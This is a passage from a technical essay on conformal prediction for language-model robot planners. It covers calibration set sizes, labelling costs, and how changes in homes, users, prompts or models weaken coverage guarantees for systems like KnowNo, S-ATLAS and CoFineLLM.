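Coverage varies considerably between small calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 calibration points and a 90% target. Average coverage is between 90% and 91%, but around 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and around 10% give less than 86%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 points for most purposes, because coverage at a 90% target then typically falls between 88% and 92%.

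### What KnowNo's 400 scenarios can promise

Ren and colleagues used N = 400 and δ = 0.01. Without an adjustment for δ, about 48% of calibration sets of this size would yield coverage below the 85% target, and 1% would yield coverage below about 80.6%.

To bring the 48% down to 1%, the calibrator has to use at least the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which corresponds to an error level of about 0.11 instead of 0.15. Average coverage rises to 357/401, or 89%, which is four points above the target, and the robot asks extra questions to reach it. For the toy-food task, with its 75% target, the same calculation gives an error level of 0.20 instead of 0.25.

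The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, with an 85% target and δ = 0.01 throughout. The labelling times assume KnowNo's speed.

| Scenarios | Error level used in calibration | Average coverage | Labelling, single-step | Labelling, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 96.1% | 11 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 0.07 | 93.1% | 23 minutes | 1 hour |
| 200 | 0.09 | 90.5% | 45 minutes | 2 hours |
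| 400 | 0.11 | 89.0% | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 87.6% | 3.75 hours | 10 hours |
| 4,000 | 0.14 | 86.3% | 15 hours | 40 hours |

All six rows have the same guarantee. With more labels, the robot asks fewer questions because it doesn't have to aim as far above its coverage target. As a rough illustration, suppose each extra point of coverage adds one question per hundred tasks and a household gives the robot ten tasks a day. Going from 50 scenarios to 400 saves about 260 questions a year for 350 extra labels, which seems worthwhile. Going from 400 to 1,000 saves about 50 questions a year for 600 extra labels, which is hard to justify for a single home.

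The dataset-conditional guarantee also requires a minimum number of calibration scenarios. The most cautious threshold available comes from the highest calibration score. Even that threshold gives coverage below 1 − ε if all N scenarios come from the easiest 1 − ε share of the distribution, which happens with probability (1−ε)^N. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires N ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε).

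| Target | Minimum for the marginal guarantee | Minimum for the dataset-conditional guarantee, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6 | 29 |
| 90% | 9 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 90 |
| 98.5% | 66 | 305 |
| 99% | 99 | 459 |

A set of 400 scenarios is therefore too small for the dataset-conditional guarantee at a 99% target and KnowNo's own δ. Ren and colleagues plot results for error levels down to 0.01, where their 400 scenarios can support only the marginal guarantee.

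Splitting a calibration set by type of instruction leaves few scenarios of each type. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe the same problem in models that stand in for slow engineering simulations, where a large dataset may contain only a few points for any one region of an aircraft. KnowNo's kitchen has seven equally likely types of instruction, so 400 scenarios contain about 57 of each. To guarantee 85% coverage for each type separately, with δ = 0.01 per type, the calibrator would have to use an error level of about 0.05. Average coverage would then be about 95%, and the robot would ask more questions. Collecting 400 scenarios of every type would take 2,800 labels, or ten and a half hours.

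*CompCPZ* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects on spoken or written instructions, does split its calibration. It calibrates separately for each family of primitives, the elements from which it builds up an instruction. It also gives a formula for a sufficient size:

n ≥ (1/(2ρ²)) · log(2/β)

Here ρ is the allowed error in the quantile and β is the risk of exceeding it. With ρ = 0.04 and β = 0.01, the formula requires 1,656 scenarios per family. KnowNo needs only 400 to keep its coverage from falling more than four points below average at the same risk. The formula requires more because it limits the error in both directions at all quantiles simultaneously, whereas calibration involves only one quantile and only needs to guard against low coverage. The formula is safe to use, but the Beta calculation requires far fewer scenarios.

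### The sizes that researchers have used

The last column below is the standard deviation of true coverage from one calibration set to another, calculated from the Beta distribution.

| Planner | Calibration scenarios | Target | Guarantee | Spread of true coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 400 | 85% | Dataset-conditional | 1.6 points |
| Introspective Planning | 400 | 85% | Dataset-conditional | 1.6 points |
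| CoFineLLM | 400 | 95% | Marginal | 1.1 points |
| S-ATLAS, main test | 30 per test scenario | 95% | Marginal | 3.1 points |
| S-ATLAS, main test | 30 per test scenario | 90% | Marginal | 5.2 points |
| S-ATLAS, comparison with a centralised planner | 20 per test scenario | 90% | Marginal | 6.3 points |

None of these papers justifies its number of calibration scenarios in detail. Ren and colleagues call a calibration set of 400 "modest-sized", and Liang and colleagues use the same size and δ.

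The calibration scenarios are often only some of those that need labels. Liang and colleagues' knowledge base contains 400 tasks that also need known correct options, which doubles the number of labelled tasks. Their tests with smaller knowledge bases suggest that around 100 would be enough. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 scenarios beyond the calibration set to fine-tune CoFineLLM. Labelling those by hand would take 40 hours at KnowNo's speed for multi-step scenarios.

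The 400 calibration scenarios were also used during fine-tuning to update the threshold as the model changed. If the final threshold was computed from the same scenarios, the scoring rule was not independent of them, and a strict guarantee would require 400 new ones.

### Thirty scenarios and a 95% target

Of these planners, only S-ATLAS was tested exactly as the marginal guarantee is stated. For each of 110 test missions, the researchers generated 30 calibration sequences, computed a threshold and planned the mission. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times. With GPT-3.5, *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* reports average success rates of 94.59% for a 90% target and 96.57% for a 95% target.

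With 30 sequences and a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30, so the threshold depends only on the worst of the 30 calibration scores. Expected coverage is 30/31, or 96.77%, close to the measured 96.57%. The success rate exceeds 95% because the set is too small to bring coverage closer to the target. Moving from one score to the next changes expected coverage by 1/31, or 3.2 points, so any target from 93.6% to 96.7% produces the same threshold.

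The result for the 90% target fits less well. Here k is 28, so expected coverage is 28/31, or 90.3%, more than four points below the measured rate. Chance could account for the gap, because if all 50 repetitions used the same 110 missions, the standard error from the choice of missions could be as large as 2.8 points.

Another likely reason is that, according to the S-ATLAS paper, the prediction set always includes the top-ranked action. The paper's shares of one-action sets and help requests add up to 100%, which is consistent with no set being empty. Under the plain rule, a set can be empty because even the best option may miss the threshold. Always including the top-ranked action can only raise coverage. If a planner's first choices are right in 94% of missions, it will succeed in at least 94%, even with a lower target.

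CoFineLLM probably works in the same way. Its success rate was 97.0% at an 85% target, 97.6% at 90% and 98.7% at 95%. With 400 calibration and 400 test scenarios, the 12-point gap at the lowest target is far too large to be sampling error. The average sizes of its prediction sets also imply that almost none of them are empty. When a planner is this accurate, a modest target has little effect, and a success rate well above the target reflects the model's accuracy more than the calibration.

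The averages for S-ATLAS also don't describe a robot that keeps a single set of 30. For a 95% target, its true coverage would follow Beta(30, 1), and the probability of coverage below c is simply c³⁰. That gives the following picture:

- half of all calibration sets have coverage above 97.7%;
- 21% have coverage below the 95% target;
- 4% have coverage below 90%;
- one in a hundred has coverage below 86%.

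Dependence on a single score also makes the threshold sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a labeller wrongly marks as correct an action to which the model assigned almost no confidence, that action's score becomes the worst, the threshold drops almost to zero, and the robot asks about nearly everything. With 400 scenarios, one such mistake moves the threshold by at most one place in the ranking.

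Thirty sequences for each of 110 missions, repeated 50 times, come to 165,000 sequences in this test. Labelling them by hand at KnowNo's multi-step speed would take 1,650 hours, so the researchers presumably drew repeatedly from a much smaller pool. That would be a reasonable way to estimate an average, but the labelling time suggests that a fresh set for every task would be impractical outside a simulator.

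### Labelling time, staged scenes and the user's patience

KnowNo's labelling times averaged 13.5 seconds per single-step scenario and 36 seconds per multi-step one. If a multi-step task means sorting three toys one at a time, the labeller spent about 12 seconds on each decision, similar to the single-step time.

For a thousand homes with 400 scenarios each, assuming for now that every home needs its own set, the labelling time is:

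| | Per home | Per thousand homes |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step tasks | 1.5 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Multi-step tasks | 4 hours | 4,000 hours |

At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, calibration would cost about $38 or $100 per home, which is small compared with the price of a robot that can tidy a kitchen. With the dataset-conditional guarantee, about ten of the thousand homes would still have coverage below 85%, because δ is 0.01, compared with about 480 with the unadjusted threshold.

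These hours cover only the labelling, and someone also has to produce the scenes. If the planner takes a text description as input, a program can generate 400 scenes in seconds, but they won't contain the mistakes that the robot's camera and object detector would make. If a technician instead takes three minutes per scene to clear a counter, set out three objects and let the robot look at them, 400 scenes take 20 hours per home. For a thousand homes, that is 20,000 hours, more than 13 times the single-step labelling. Multi-step tasks would take longer because the technician or the robot has to move the objects after each correct action.

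Collecting requests from the household avoids the staging but takes up the user's time. At ten requests a day, 400 requests take 40 days. If explaining each one takes 15 seconds, the user spends only 100 minutes in total, but is interrupted 400 times before the robot has a valid threshold.

The extra burden depends on how often the planner would ask for help anyway. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of its kitchen tasks after calibration, so about 270 of the 400 questions would have come up regardless. S-ATLAS with GPT-3.5 asked for help in 4.4% of its decisions at a 90% target and 8.1% at 95%. For a planner like that, nearly all the questions in the collection period would be extra. Calibration at home therefore feels more intrusive with a better planner, although the number of labels stays the same.

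Computing the scores takes machine time but little human effort. KnowNo uses two prompts per decision, so 400 single-step scenarios take 800 calls. S-ATLAS sends one query for each action and robot pair, so with its 28 actions and 15 robots it sends 420 queries per time step. By running queries in parallel, it designed a plan in 0.4 minutes on average.

### A tenfold lower error level

An 85% success rate is low for a household appliance. A manufacturer that wanted 98.5% would have to cut the error level from 15% to 1.5%.

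It could keep the 400 scenarios, since the minimum for this target at δ = 0.01 is 305, but it would have to use the highest of the 400 scores as the threshold to meet the guarantee. Average coverage would then be 400/401, or 99.75%, which amounts to a target failure rate of 0.25%, one-sixth of what the user accepts. The robot would ask many more questions, and one strange scenario or wrong label would determine how many.

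The manufacturer would need about 4,500 scenarios to keep its margin in the same proportion as KnowNo's, where calibration runs at about 73% of the accepted error level. How accurately the threshold can be placed depends on how many scenarios are hard enough to fall beyond the point where it should lie. About 60 of 400 scenarios do at a 15% error level, but only 6 do at 1.5%, which is too few to locate that point accurately.

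| | 15% error level, 400 scenarios | 1.5% error level, 4,500 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step labelling per home | 1.5 hours | 17 hours |
| Multi-step labelling per home | 4 hours | 45 hours |
| Single-step labelling, thousand homes | 1,500 hours | 16,900 hours |
| Multi-step labelling, thousand homes | 4,000 hours | 45,000 hours |
| Collection at ten requests a day | 40 days | 450 days |

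The labels would also have to be more accurate. If labellers wrongly accept the planner's choice in 1% of scenarios, the error matters little when the user tolerates a 15% failure rate, but it can use up two-thirds of the allowance when the user tolerates only 1.5%. Having a second person check every label would roughly double the labelling time.

A lower error level also makes the robot ask the user for help more often. CoFineLLM asked for help in 1.0% of steps at an 85% target, 4.4% at 90%, 9.7% at 95% and 13.3% at 96%. S-ATLAS, using the older and weaker Llama 2-7b, asked for help in 25% of decisions at a 90% target and 40% at 95%. More calibration scenarios can remove questions caused by an overcautious threshold, but not those caused by the planner's own uncertainty.

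A lower planning error also doesn't help much if the robot often drops things. Even if its plans were right 98.5% of the time, KnowNo's kitchen robot would finish only about 85% of its tasks, so the manufacturer would gain more by spending the money on a better gripper first.

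## Which changes in homes, objects, instructions and users void the guarantee

A larger calibration set makes the threshold more reliable, but only for the scenario distribution that the set came from. A robot that moves to another home encounters different rooms, objects, requests and people. Any one of these changes voids the guarantee, because the new scenarios are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scenarios. Actual coverage may then fall sharply, barely change or even rise, depending on which part of the scenario changed.

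### Covariate shift and intent shift

The probability of a scenario with environment e, instruction ℓ and goal g has two factors:

P(e, ℓ, g) = P(e, ℓ) × P(g | e, ℓ)

Covariate shift changes only the first factor, which is how often a scene and an instruction occur together ("covariate" is a statistical term for a model's input). Intent shift changes the second factor, which is how often users who give that instruction in that scene have a particular goal in mind. In KnowNo's kitchen, "put the Coke in the drawer" is equally likely to mean either drawer. Covariate shift occurs if a new household says this more often but still means each drawer half of the time, and intent shift occurs if the household always means the bottom drawer.

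The planner's input includes the scene and the instruction but not the goal. Covariate shift therefore leaves traces in the robot's logs, such as unfamiliar object names or longer requests, while intent shift may leave none. If two people say the same words in front of the same counter but want different things, the prompt, confidences and prediction set will still be the same.

### A home with more ambiguous requests

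Suppose a threshold covers the correct action in 98% of clear requests and 72% of ambiguous ones, and the calibration set contains equal numbers of each. Average coverage is 85%, which is exactly the target. In a home where 90% of the requests are ambiguous, average coverage is:

0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 72% = 74.6%

The planner handles each request as well as before, but the robot now fails in about 25 of every 100 tasks instead of 15. As *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) points out, a marginal guarantee allows low coverage in one region if high coverage elsewhere offsets it. This home has too few clear requests to offset the ambiguous ones.

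Coverage falls by the change in the share of ambiguous requests times the difference in coverage between the two kinds of request, or 0.4 × 26 = 10.4 points. If both kinds had 85% coverage, the mix would not affect coverage. Coverage can't fall below 72% in a home where users make only these two kinds of request. There is no such minimum for a kind of request that calibration never included.

At the help rates that Liang and colleagues measured for clear and ambiguous tasks, this household's robot would ask for help in 81% of tasks, compared with 61% under the calibration mix. The owner might well think the robot is being more careful because it asks more often, but it would also fail more often.

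### A user with the opposite tastes

KnowNo's food-sorting robot puts foods the user likes on a blue plate and the others on a green one. Ren and colleagues calibrated it for one simulated person with 28 preferences, such as liking avocado, and listed ten of them in the prompt.

Suppose the robot goes to someone with exactly the opposite tastes, but nobody changes the list in the prompt. Only an avocado is on the table. The planner gives a confidence of 0.85 to the blue plate and 0.10 to the green one, and the threshold is 0.20 (all three numbers are invented). The prediction set contains only the blue plate, so the robot acts without asking.

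| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's input | Avocado, list of ten tastes | The same |
| Prediction set | Blue plate | Blue plate |
| Correct action | Blue plate | Green plate |
| Nonconformity score | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Outcome | Success | Failure |

For cheese, the planner might give 0.50 to one plate and 0.40 to the other. Both plates then enter the set, so the robot asks, and either person gets the right result. The robot can therefore succeed for the second person only when it asks or when it would have confidently misplaced the food for the first. A planner that correctly guessed all of the first person's tastes with full confidence would have 0% coverage for the second.

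The real robot asked for help at 58% of steps. If the steps were independent and every question offered both plates, it would have asked at all three steps in about 20% of tasks, so coverage for the second person would be roughly 20%, against a target of 75%. This estimate is probably somewhat too low, because the planner sees the actions already taken. Once the second person has sent a carrot to the green plate, the input differs from anything the first person would have produced, and a capable language model might draw the right conclusion.

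If the second person's own tastes replaced the ten in the prompt, the planner could infer that someone who likes pretzels, crackers and M&Ms and dislikes corn and celery also likes donuts. The difference between the two people would then be part of the input, and coverage would depend on how well the planner predicts preferences from an unfamiliar list.

Few people have the opposite tastes, but smaller disagreements can also reduce coverage. Under KnowNo's sampling rule, each food appears on 3/28 of the tables, or 10.7%. A user who agrees with the simulated person about everything except avocado could therefore lose up to about 11 percentage points of coverage.

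Intent shift can also raise coverage, for example when the planner always picks the top drawer and the user always means the top drawer.

### Rooms, objects, wording and task length

The table summarises how each change affects the guarantee when the rest of the scenario, the language model, the prompt and the camera stay the same.

| Change | Kind of shift | Effect on coverage | What the user would notice |
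|---|---|---|---|
| New room or layout | Covariate | May fall or rise | Perhaps a different help rate |
| New objects | Covariate | May fall or rise | More questions if many objects are alike |
| New wording, same meaning | Covariate | May fall or rise | Perhaps a different help rate |
| More ambiguous requests | Covariate | Falls if they had lower coverage in calibration | More questions and more failures |
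| Extra steps in each task | Covariate | Cannot rise, and usually falls | More tasks with one wrong step |
| Same words, different meaning | Intent | Falls where the robot used to act correctly without asking | Wrong actions, with no more questions than before |

A new room affects the scores only through the planner's input. KnowNo's kitchen prompt lists the counter, two drawers, three bins and the objects on the counter, but not the size of the room or the position of the door, so a kitchen that differs only in size or door position produces the same scores. A third drawer matters because "the drawer" then has three possible meanings. If each is equally likely and the robot always chooses the top drawer without asking, it fails two-thirds of the time instead of half. Layout matters more when the task is to find a route, as Feliren and colleagues found when they moved their navigation agents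 to unfamiliar buildings.

New objects are often harmless if the language model handles them well. A planner can probably fetch a lemonade with about the same confidence as a Sprite. The number of similar objects is a bigger concern. With three objects on the counter, as in calibration, KnowNo's four proposals usually cover every plausible reading. If a family owns six mugs and asks for "the mug", the proposals leave out at least two of them. If the planner has no information about which mug the user means, the right one is missing at least a third of the time, and "not listed" is then the correct answer. The calibration scenarios contained few cases like this, so the threshold may well be too high for them.

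Rewording a request is covariate shift if the meaning stays the same. Covariate shift is harder to separate from intent shift when the user changes, because a new speaker may also mean something different by a phrase such as "a couple of blocks".

Extra text in the prompt can matter as much as the wording of the request. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated four language models on multiple-choice questions with a 90% target, then added answers from peers to the input. The questions and correct answers stayed the same, but coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and improved when they unanimously gave the correct one. A household robot could have a similar problem if its prompt included earlier conversation, such as two family members agreeing that the metal bowl is fine in the microwave.

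Task length is the one change whose direction is predictable. Because the worst step sets a task's score, adding steps can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a threshold gives 85% coverage on three-step tasks, and that errors at different steps are independent and equally likely. Coverage per step is then 94.7%, and whole-task coverage depends on length as follows:

| Steps in the task | Whole-task coverage |
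|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 6 | 72% |
| 10 | 58% |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that errors are independent. A planner that misunderstands a request may get several steps of the same task wrong, so the errors fall in fewer tasks. Still, a robot calibrated on short errands needs a new calibration before its owner can rely on the same success rate when it cooks a meal.

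A new user typically brings several of these changes at once: different objects, different phrasing, a different share of vague requests, and different meanings for some of those requests. Their effects on the success rate can partly cancel out, so an unchanged rate in one new home is weak evidence about the rate in the next.

### How far coverage can fall

The loss, which *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* calls the coverage gap, has a general limit. We can derive a version for a robot that moves from one scenario distribution to another. As before, F(s) is the probability that a score from the old distribution is at most s. Let G(s) be the same probability for the new distribution, and let d be the total variation distance between the two score distributions.

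1. Calibration yields a value q̂. For that value, coverage is F(q̂) in the old setting and G(q̂) in the new one.
2. "The score is at most q̂" is a single event, so by the definition of total variation distance its two probabilities differ by at most d. Therefore G(q̂) ≥ F(q̂) − d.
3. This holds for every possible q̂, so it also holds on average over calibration sets. The average of F(q̂) is at least 1 − ε.

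The result is:

new coverage ≥ 1 − ε − d

If d is 0.05, a robot with an 85% coverage target keeps at least 80% coverage. With a dataset-conditional guarantee, step 2 alone is enough, because any calibration set that gives at least 85% coverage in the old setting gives at least 80% in the new one.

The bound is a worst case and is often loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the distance between scores is never larger than the distance between the data points that produced them, so a distance between scenario distributions can replace d. In the example with ambiguous requests, that distance is 0.4, because 40% of the probability moves from clear requests to ambiguous ones. The bound then guarantees only 45% coverage, while actual coverage is 74.6%. *C-GRPO* (2026) found the same pattern when it calibrated a language model on grade-school mathematics problems and tested it on increasingly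 different questions. Even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, coverage stayed well above the bound.

The bound is loose partly because the total variation distance considers every event, when only one matters. Step 2 needs only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between F and G at any one value. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) notes that this distance is often much smaller than the total variation distance, so it gives tighter coverage bounds. Both distances ignore the direction of the change. If every task in the new home were easier, the new scores could have no overlap with the old ones. Then d would be 1 and the bound would guarantee no coverage, even though actual coverage had risen to 100%.

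A user can rarely determine d. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without knowing the formulas for both distributions. If 400 scores from one home and 400 from another are recorded to many decimal places, almost no value appears in both lists. The values in the first list then make up 100% of the first sample and roughly 0% of the second, so the estimated distance is close to 1 even if the two homes are identical. Grouping the scores into ranges avoids this, but the estimate then depends on the ranges chosen.

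Estimating d requires labelled tasks from the new home, which is a more basic obstacle. Anyone who has enough of them can measure coverage directly, and with fewer tasks, by counting how often the prediction set contains the correct action.

Comparing only the inputs requires no labels, but it can't detect intent shift. For the two people with opposite tastes, the distance between the inputs is 0, while the distance between the full scenarios, including their goals, is 1. Comparing inputs can also raise false alarms. Any two real kitchens contain different things, so comparing object lists would give a distance near 1 for almost every move, including harmless ones.

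### CoFineLLM on unfamiliar grids

Wang and colleagues directly tested how a shift affects a language-model planner. They kept the threshold from CoFineLLM's original 8×8 grids and gave the planner 80 scenarios on 3×5 grids with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The four task types stayed the same. They also tested a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no penalty for large prediction sets. The target was 95% throughout.

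| | CoFineLLM, original grids | CoFineLLM, new grids | Baseline, original grids | Baseline, new grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.7% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| Steps with a question | 9.7% | 6% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Missions with no question | 49.8% | 71.7% | 41.2% | 58.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both planners keep their coverage despite the shift. The figures support this, but the test was mild. Both planners started 3.7 points above the target, so they could lose some coverage without missing it. The new grids were also smaller, with opposite corners six moves apart on the 3×5 grid, compared with ten in the original grid's open area. Shorter missions have fewer steps at which the planner can go wrong, which would raise coverage if the objects stayed the same. The large increase in missions without any question is consistent with shorter missions. In this covariate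 shift, one change probably made the tasks harder and another made them easier.

The baseline's result is less reassuring than its coverage suggests. Its failure rate rose from 1.3% (about 5 of 400 scenarios) to 4.9% (about 4 of 80), even though the missions were probably shorter, and it asked for help slightly less often. Chance could just barely explain the rise in failures. If the difference is real, the planner became less accurate on the new objects without becoming less confident, and someone monitoring only the help rate would have missed the drop in accuracy.

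Eighty scenarios can't rule out a considerable loss of coverage. The averages come from three runs, but if these used the same 80 scenarios, they add little information about other grids. Using standard 95% confidence intervals:

- 78 successes out of 80, close to CoFineLLM's result, are compatible with true coverage as low as 91%;
- 76 out of 80, close to the baseline's, are compatible with true coverage as low as 88%.

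If true coverage had dropped to 90%, with failures at twice the accepted rate, a test of this size would still produce 76 or more successes about 9% of the time.

The experiment provides no evidence about intent shift, because its explicit instructions left no hidden goal that could change.

### AmbiK's ambiguous kitchen requests

KnowNo's kitchen scenes contain three objects. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) has more crowded scenes, with an average of 22.8 objects each. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks described in text, with an average of 7.4 actions per plan. The two tasks in a pair can differ by a single word. In one pair, one instruction is to fill the glass food storage container with honey, and the other omits "glass" even though there is also a plastic container.

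The ambiguous tasks fall into three groups, according to what it takes to resolve them. In 42% of pairs, only the user's preference resolves the ambiguity, so the robot should ask. In 42.5%, common sense is enough, such as knowing that a toaster is for toasting bread. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as choosing a plate that can go in the microwave.

The researchers tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods. LAP multiplies each option's confidence by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe in the scene. LofreeCP works with models whose probabilities aren't available. It samples many answers and uses how often each one appears and how similar they are. The researchers calibrated each method on 100 AmbiK examples, half of them clear and half ambiguous, with a target of 80%. They tested on 800 other AmbiK examples.

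The table shows the intent coverage rate, the share of expected keywords (such as "glass") that appear in the prediction set. The last column gives the help rate for clear tasks and for tasks that depend on preference.

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety | Help rate, clear / preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 9% | 2% | 7% | 6% | 0% / 0% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 8% | 2% | 7% | 7% | 0% / 0% |
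| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 14% | 12% | 11% | 9% | 22% / 18% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 36% | 17% | 16% | 18% | 52% / 50% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 29% | 13% | 17% | 22% | 8% / 8% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 30% | 75% / 77% |

All six combinations found more keywords for clear tasks than for ambiguous ones. None asked noticeably more often when only the user could know the answer. With GPT-4, KnowNo never asked. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that AmbiK is very difficult for current methods and that a language model's probabilities are a poor measure of its uncertainty.

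The calibration and test examples came from the same dataset, so these results shouldn't be read as the effect of a shift. Coverage should be close to 80% however poor the model is, so a rate of 9% on clear tasks suggests that something else went wrong. Keyword matching can miss a correct action that uses other words, so it is not the same as coverage. The published figures are also inconsistent. KnowNo's help rate with GPT-4 is zero, yet its prediction set was larger for the ambiguous task in 16% of pairs. By the paper's definition, the larger set would have to contain at least two options, which should trigger a question.

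The way AmbiK labels preference tasks probably contributed. During calibration, any object on a shortlist counts as correct, such as either the plastic or the glass container, but during testing only the one the user wants counts. The scene and instruction stay the same while the standard for a correct action gets stricter, so the benchmark in effect has a built-in intent shift. This explanation is consistent with preference tasks having the lowest keyword rate for KnowNo and LAP with GPT-4, but it can't explain the poor results on clear tasks.

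KnowNo succeeded 79% of the time on its own kitchen tasks in a rerun with GPT-3.5. Calibrating on those tasks and testing on AmbiK's would show how the method performs when a robot moves from a tidy counter to a crowded kitchen, but Ivanova and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Moving a threshold between homes or people

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that calibrates a language-model planner in one home, or for one user, and applies the threshold to another. Labelling text descriptions of 400 single-step scenarios from each of two homes would take only about three hours at KnowNo's speed, and researchers could then try each home's threshold on the other home's tasks. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of systems.

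Two studies concern robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A separate detector monitors the model's internal state and raises an alarm when the robot seems about to fail. Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in 14 experiments in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. On familiar tasks, one standard conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of the experiments, depending on the target. On unfamiliar tasks, it did so in at most 21%.

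Many individual calibration sets miss a marginal target even without any shift, so the first figure is not alarming. The drop to 21% is more informative, although the threshold can't account for all of it. The detector's training data also left out the unfamiliar tasks, so its scores were probably less accurate on them. A general-purpose language model trained on text about most kitchen objects might show a smaller drop.

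Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter calibration that limits missed failures as well as false alarms, each with 90% confidence. It produced no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. When it produced one, the false-alarm target was met in every run on familiar tasks and in 40–86% of runs on unfamiliar ones. A stricter calibration leaves some room for error after a shift, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

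*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the threshold. Its test conditions included clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. One comparison kept the detector's training data the same and added altered scenes and paraphrases only to the calibration data. The alarms then separated failed runs from successful ones better than when calibration used the original conditions alone. The score for this separation rose from 0.33 to 0.44 in simulation and from 0.26 to 0.34 on a real robot, both with the same type of robot model. The score doesn't measure coverage, so it doesn't show how far a 90% guarantee would have fallen.

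The best available comparison for using a threshold calibrated on some people with someone else is a study of phone motion data. In *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings*, Garcia-Ceja, Garcia-Banuelos and Jourdan (2023) used data from 16 people to recognise six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. They trained four kinds of classifier on everyone except the person they were testing. With a 95% target, calibrating on the other people gave coverage between 88.0% and 93.9%, while calibrating the same classifiers on some of the tested person's own data gave between 95.5% and 99.9%.

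The higher coverage required larger prediction sets. For the most accurate classifier, the average set grew from 1.4 activities to 2.0. For another, it grew from 3.0 to almost 6, so the sets contained nearly every activity and a robot using them would ask about nearly everything.

The falls of one to seven points are modest, but they can't be used to predict the falls for household requests. The phone data probably combine covariate shift with something like intent shift, because people walk differently and the same movement may be walking for one person and climbing stairs for another. But people's bodies limit how much their walking can differ, and there is no similar limit on what they mean by "the usual mug".

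## How changes to the model, prompt or perception void the guarantee

A robot can lose its guarantee even if its home and users stay the same. Suppose a family makes the same requests in the same kitchen, but an update replaces the robot's language model. The planner may now assign different confidences to the correct actions. This change in how the system scores the same tasks is score shift.

The rank proof assumes that the planner scores every scenario by the same fixed rule. That rule includes every step from the scene to the final confidence, including the camera, the object detector, the prompt, the model and its numerical settings. After an update to any of these, the calibration scores come from the old rule and new scores come from the updated one, so the scores are no longer exchangeable, even though the scenarios still are.

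Score shift usually starts with a change the operator made, unlike a shift in tasks or users. The operator can look up when the change happened and can often restore the guarantee by reinstalling the old version.

### Changes that move the confidences

The likeliest causes in a robot are:

- a new version of the language model, which a cloud provider may install without changing the model's name;
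- quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision so that they fit on a smaller computer;
- a different temperature, the setting that makes a model's probabilities more even or more extreme;
- a reworded prompt, including new worked examples or the same facts in a different order;
- a new object detector, which may describe an unchanged counter in different words;
- further training of the policy, the model that controls the robot's movements, if the planner chooses among movements that the policy proposes.

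Temperature is the easiest to follow in numbers. If p(y) is the confidence in option y at temperature 1, the confidence at temperature t is:

p(y)^(1/t) / Σ p(y′)^(1/t)

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a user wants the Coke in the middle drawer, the planner prefers the top one, and calibration at temperature 1 gave a threshold of 0.21 (the confidences are invented).

| Option | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
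|---|---|---|---|
| Top drawer (wrong) | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Middle drawer (correct) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Each of the other three | under 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| What the robot does | Uses the top drawer | Asks | Asks |

The planner ranks the options in the same order at all three temperatures, so a test of its first choices would not distinguish between them. Yet at the lowest temperature, the robot stops asking and makes a mistake.

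In S-ATLAS, the robots choose their actions in turn, and an uncertain robot can have the whole team choose again in a different order. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* reports that this reordering can change the size of the prediction sets, even though it changes the prompt only slightly. The researchers argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration sequences can use varying orders too.

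That argument works for an order drawn at random. It is less convincing when the robots keep trying new orders until every set contains only one action, because this favours small sets whether or not they contain the correct action. If the first order gives a set with the correct action and a wrong one, and the second order gives a set with only the wrong one, the robots will settle on the second order.

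In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models read other agents' wrong answers. This was also a score shift. The correct answer dropped out of the prediction set in about 20% of cases and entered it in about 3%.

### Twelve configurations of the same model

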